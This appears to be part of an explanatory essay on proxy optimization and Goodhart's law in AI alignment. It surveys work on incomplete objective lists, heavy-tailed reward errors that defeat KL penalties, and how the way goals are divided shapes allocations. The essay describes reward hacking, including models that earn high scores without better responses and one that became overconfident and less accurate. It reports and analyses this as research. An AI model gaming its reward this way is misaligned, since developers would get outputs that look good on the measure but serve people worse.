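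Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but program it to pursue only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and the site starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement can raise the total to 20, with 5 of all four. If the shift continues until diversity and wellbeing reach zero, the site ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, a total of 14.1.

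A second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, if any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. One set of sufficient conditions is that utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, that each extra unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed amount, and that the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

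Diminishing returns in what people value support using a concave rule, but they also make it more harmful to leave a goal off the list. If every unit of the three goals in the first example counted the same, the splits (6, 6, 0) and (4, 4, 4) would be equally good.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the second theorem shows only what would happen if the minimum were low enough. The theorem also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition: some goal the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that goal at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than at the start.

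In the example with ln(1 + *x*), an agent that starts with 3 units on each goal has a total value of 4.16, and moving to (6, 6, 0) lowers it to 3.89. If the agent starts with 2 units on each goal, the incomplete list leaves it better off, because its value rises from 3.30 to 3.89. Neth's condition holds in the first case and fails in the second. Neither Neth nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how quickly the decline comes.

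Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on a score for quality minus a penalty for length. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, which the penalty did not cover. Without the length penalty, training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

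### When the true goal is uncertain

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post *When Goodharting is optimal* suggests how diminishing returns could still help. He supposes that the agent doesn't know which goal on its list is the true one, rather than that the list is wrong. In his example, a robot can move between a left and a right square. It assigns a 50.1% chance that only time on the left counts and a 49.9% chance that only time on the right does. If every turn is worth the same, it should stay on the left forever.

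Armstrong argues that this policy isn't reckless, because before anyone knew which goal was more likely, a supporter of either would have preferred it to one that wasted turns moving back and forth. That conclusion changes when the goals have diminishing returns.

Suppose the agent has 12 units, spends *x* of them on the first goal, and thinks that goal is the true one with probability *p*. Its expected value is

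linear returns: *px* + (1 − *p*)(12 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 12 whenever *p* > ½

logarithmic returns: *p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(12 − *x*), which is highest where *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(12 − *x*), so *x* = 12*p*

When *p* = 0.6, all 12 units of effort go to the likelier goal if returns are linear. If returns are logarithmic, the likelier goal gets 7.2 units and the other gets 4.8. The exact proportions depend on the curve, and square-root returns would give 8.3 and 3.7. At Armstrong's odds, logarithmic returns lead to an almost even split, so a small mistake about the probabilities has only a small effect.

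This is a good argument for a concave rule, and it doesn't assume that balance is valuable in itself. But it works only if the true goal is among the candidates. A goal with a probability of zero gets no effort, which brings back the original problem. Armstrong considers this the extreme case of a wider problem. An agent that favours simple explanations of what people want may give the true goal a very low probability because it is complicated. At 1%, the goal would get 0.12 of the 12 units. An agent could set aside some probability for goals nobody has thought of, but it wouldn't know what to do with the effort assigned to them, except perhaps leave it unused.

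Armstrong also points out that uncertainty matters less when one action serves several candidate goals. If the robot considered two goals almost equally likely, it would choose a square that scored 0.7 by one and 0.5 by the other even without diminishing returns, because that square would average about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for either extreme.

### When errors have heavy tails

A goal can also be on the list but badly measured, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. How much this matters depends on how often the measure is extremely wrong. Errors are called heavy-tailed if very large ones are much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

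*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how selective one can be before a proxy stops helping. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. If both the goal and the error follow bell curves, the paper's rough formula implies that the proxy remains useful even for picking the top one in 50 billion. If the errors follow a power law with heavier tails than the goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. In that case, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

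Developers of language models usually limit the damage with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. For example, suppose a model's responses are worthless, so their scores consist only of error, and a score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³. The table shows what happens if the model learns to produce very high scores more often.

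| New chance of a very high score | Score exceeds | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Gain in average logarithm of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 0.001 |

The model can keep the same gain in its average score while shrinking the penalty towards zero by making the errors larger and rarer. Taking the logarithm of each score prevents this, because the logarithm of a power law has light tails. Applying a curve to the average score would not prevent it. Kwa and colleagues show that if a bounded function caps the reward from a high average, the best policies still earn nearly all of that reward while staying close to the original model, and their responses are no better than the original model's.

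Another remedy changes the penalty instead of the score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which penalizes a model more strongly than KL divergence does for making very rare outputs common. With its order set to 2, Rényi divergence would be about 11.5 in the first row of the table and 16.1 in the second, so rarer and larger errors no longer reduce the penalty. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward, higher orders kept the scores closer to a separate reference reward than KL divergence did.

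A concave transformation has no effect if the agent picks the option with the highest score on a single measure, because any increasing curve keeps the options in the same order. It can matter when the agent combines several goals. Suppose one option scores (5, 5), and another appears to score (1, 1,000) but is really (1, 1). A sum of logarithms still ranks the second option higher, at 6.9 to 3.2. Atkinson's rule at ε = 2 ranks the first higher, with an equivalent level of 5 compared with about 2, because its curve has a ceiling. With a curve that has no ceiling, a large enough error can still change the ranking, though it has to be larger than it would be under a plain sum.

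A ceiling causes problems when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns have heavy tails, so if developers compress them into a fixed range, the agent has no reason to take huge gains or losses into account. In some Atari games, however, researchers limit each change in score to between −1 and 1 without doing harm.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two language reward models looked mostly light-tailed, but light tails offer limited reassurance if the errors depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader makes errors with a standard deviation of 2, but only on options within 1 of average quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options. Majka and El-Mhamdi model a case where large errors go with low quality, and find that lighter tails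 make performance on the goal fall faster as the score rises.

### When the options have heavy tails

Heavy tails can weaken the case for compromise even when every measure is accurate. In *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* (2024), niplav considers ways of helping wild animals, each scored for popularity and effectiveness. If both scores follow bell curves, some of the best options do well on both. If both are lognormal, so that most scores are modest and a few are enormous, the best options tend to excel on one score and do poorly on the other. niplav concludes that in such cases one should usually choose an extreme option.

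Suppose the best options are (20, 1), (8, 8) and (1, 20). The two extremes have the higher plain sum, 21 against 16, but the compromise has the higher sum of logarithms, 4.2 against 3.0. If scores are lognormal, their logarithms follow a bell curve, which restores the case for compromise. A commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* similarly suggested that a nonlinear utility might remove the heavy tail, and added that drawing both scores on one chart already implies a way of comparing them.

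The argument still has some force. If one extreme were (100, 1), its sum of logarithms would be 4.6, still higher than that of (8, 8). An agent that can divide its budget may not need a compromise option at all, because it can get a balanced result from projects that each look badly over-optimized. niplav suggests combining options that each excel in one respect. If results are proportional to spending, putting half the budget into each of the original extremes gives (10.5, 10.5), which is better than (8, 8) on both scores.

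### One goal or two

Even a complete list can distort the result, because the allocation under a concave rule depends on how the goals are divided up. Suppose an agent divides 12 units between health and friendship to maximize the sum of their logarithms, so each gets 6. If someone splits health into "physical health" and "mental health", each of the three items gets 4 units, so health as a whole gets 8 and friendship drops to 4, although the agent's values have not changed. If health were split into 11 parts, friendship would get one unit.

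The plain sum does not have this problem, because splitting health into two parts leaves the total unchanged. Every strictly concave rule that treats the items alike does have it, whatever the value of ε, because an even split of effort always scores highest when effort is equally productive on every item. The strict concavity that prevents neglect therefore also makes the result depend on the number of items.

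If a goal has been divided in two, adjusting the weights can restore the original allocation, but halving them works only for logarithms. Each half needs 2^(−ε) times the original weight, which is 0.71 for square roots, 0.5 for logarithms and 0.25 at ε = 2. Halving the weights under square roots would give health 4 units in total instead of 6.

Another solution is to add up the parts of health before applying the curve, as UNDP does when it averages its two schooling scores. But the agent could then neglect mental health entirely. Combining the parts with a geometric mean avoids this, and if the curve is logarithmic, it is the same as halving the weights. All these solutions require someone to decide which items belong to the same goal.

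Lamparth and colleagues assume in their theory that no feature they track is an exact combination of the others. Applying the same condition to a list of goals would reveal a goal that appears twice under different names. It would not settle whether physical and mental health are one goal or two, because they are related but not identical.

The problem applies to real proposals. Smith and colleagues suggest guarding against Goodhart effects by giving an AI system a wide range of goals, so that each goal limits the harm done in pursuing the others. For example, a goal of human autonomy would count against making people happy in a "gilded cage". Their list includes fulfilling preferences, happiness, autonomy, equality, diversity, and a group of predictability, explainability, corrigibility (accepting correction) and interruptibility. Under a sum of logarithms, this group gets a sixth of the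 effort if it counts as one goal, but four ninths if its members count separately. Smith and colleagues call setting the relative scales of goals a key problem and ask whether a system could learn them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal to reduce the effect of errors in any one of them. A concave rule would have to treat those proxies as a group. Otherwise, a goal would get more effort just because people had found more ways to measure it.

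### Who draws up the list

Neth compares goals to parties bargaining over fixed resources, and the proxy to a deal that only some of them reach. In this analogy, leaving a goal off the list excludes a party from the bargaining, and splitting a goal in two gives a party a second vote. So whoever writes the list can decide much of the outcome before anyone chooses a formula.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the list as circumstances change. At each step, people would list the goal that would benefit most from more resources and the one that would lose least by giving some up, and the robot would keep everything else constant. Suppose three goals with logarithmic value start with 8, 3 and 1 units. The robot first balances the largest and smallest, which gives 4.5, 3 and 4.5. Balancing the second goal with one of the others gives 3.75, 3.75 and 4.5. Further rounds approach 4 each,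 which is the best possible result, even though no list contains more than two goals.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every goal and know how much each matters at the moment, when they use proxies because they often can't do that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is also hard to keep unlisted goals constant if nobody knows what they are. Neth suggests instead that people stop optimizing when things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. They would need only a general sense of whether life is improving, but the harm may appear late or be caused by something other than the optimizing.

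Testing can reveal some omissions. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish removing a fault from replacing it with another, even if the testers know the true value of every response. They recommend testing what the model produces after optimization and checking features that the correction did not target, such as confidence and flattery, though someone must still think of the right features to check. None of the 30 published works they reviewed reported enough evidence that its method had removed a bias without causing other harm.

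People can also spend more time working out what they want. *Don't Over-Optimize Things* suggests that intuition often tracks purposes a person has not made explicit. It also estimates that if every doubling of the time spent thinking about the purpose improves the results by 10%, one should spend about 12% of the available time doing so.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that more careful engineering is unlikely ever to produce a complete list. It compares an AI system's objective to an employment contract, which can't cover every situation. Workers fill the gaps partly by considering what their community thinks is wrong. Someone hired to move furniture quickly won't normally drive through a neighbour's garden, even if the contract doesn't mention gardens. The paper argues that AI systems will need the same ability. This could protect goals that nobody thought to list,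 but would do little to protect those the community itself overlooks.
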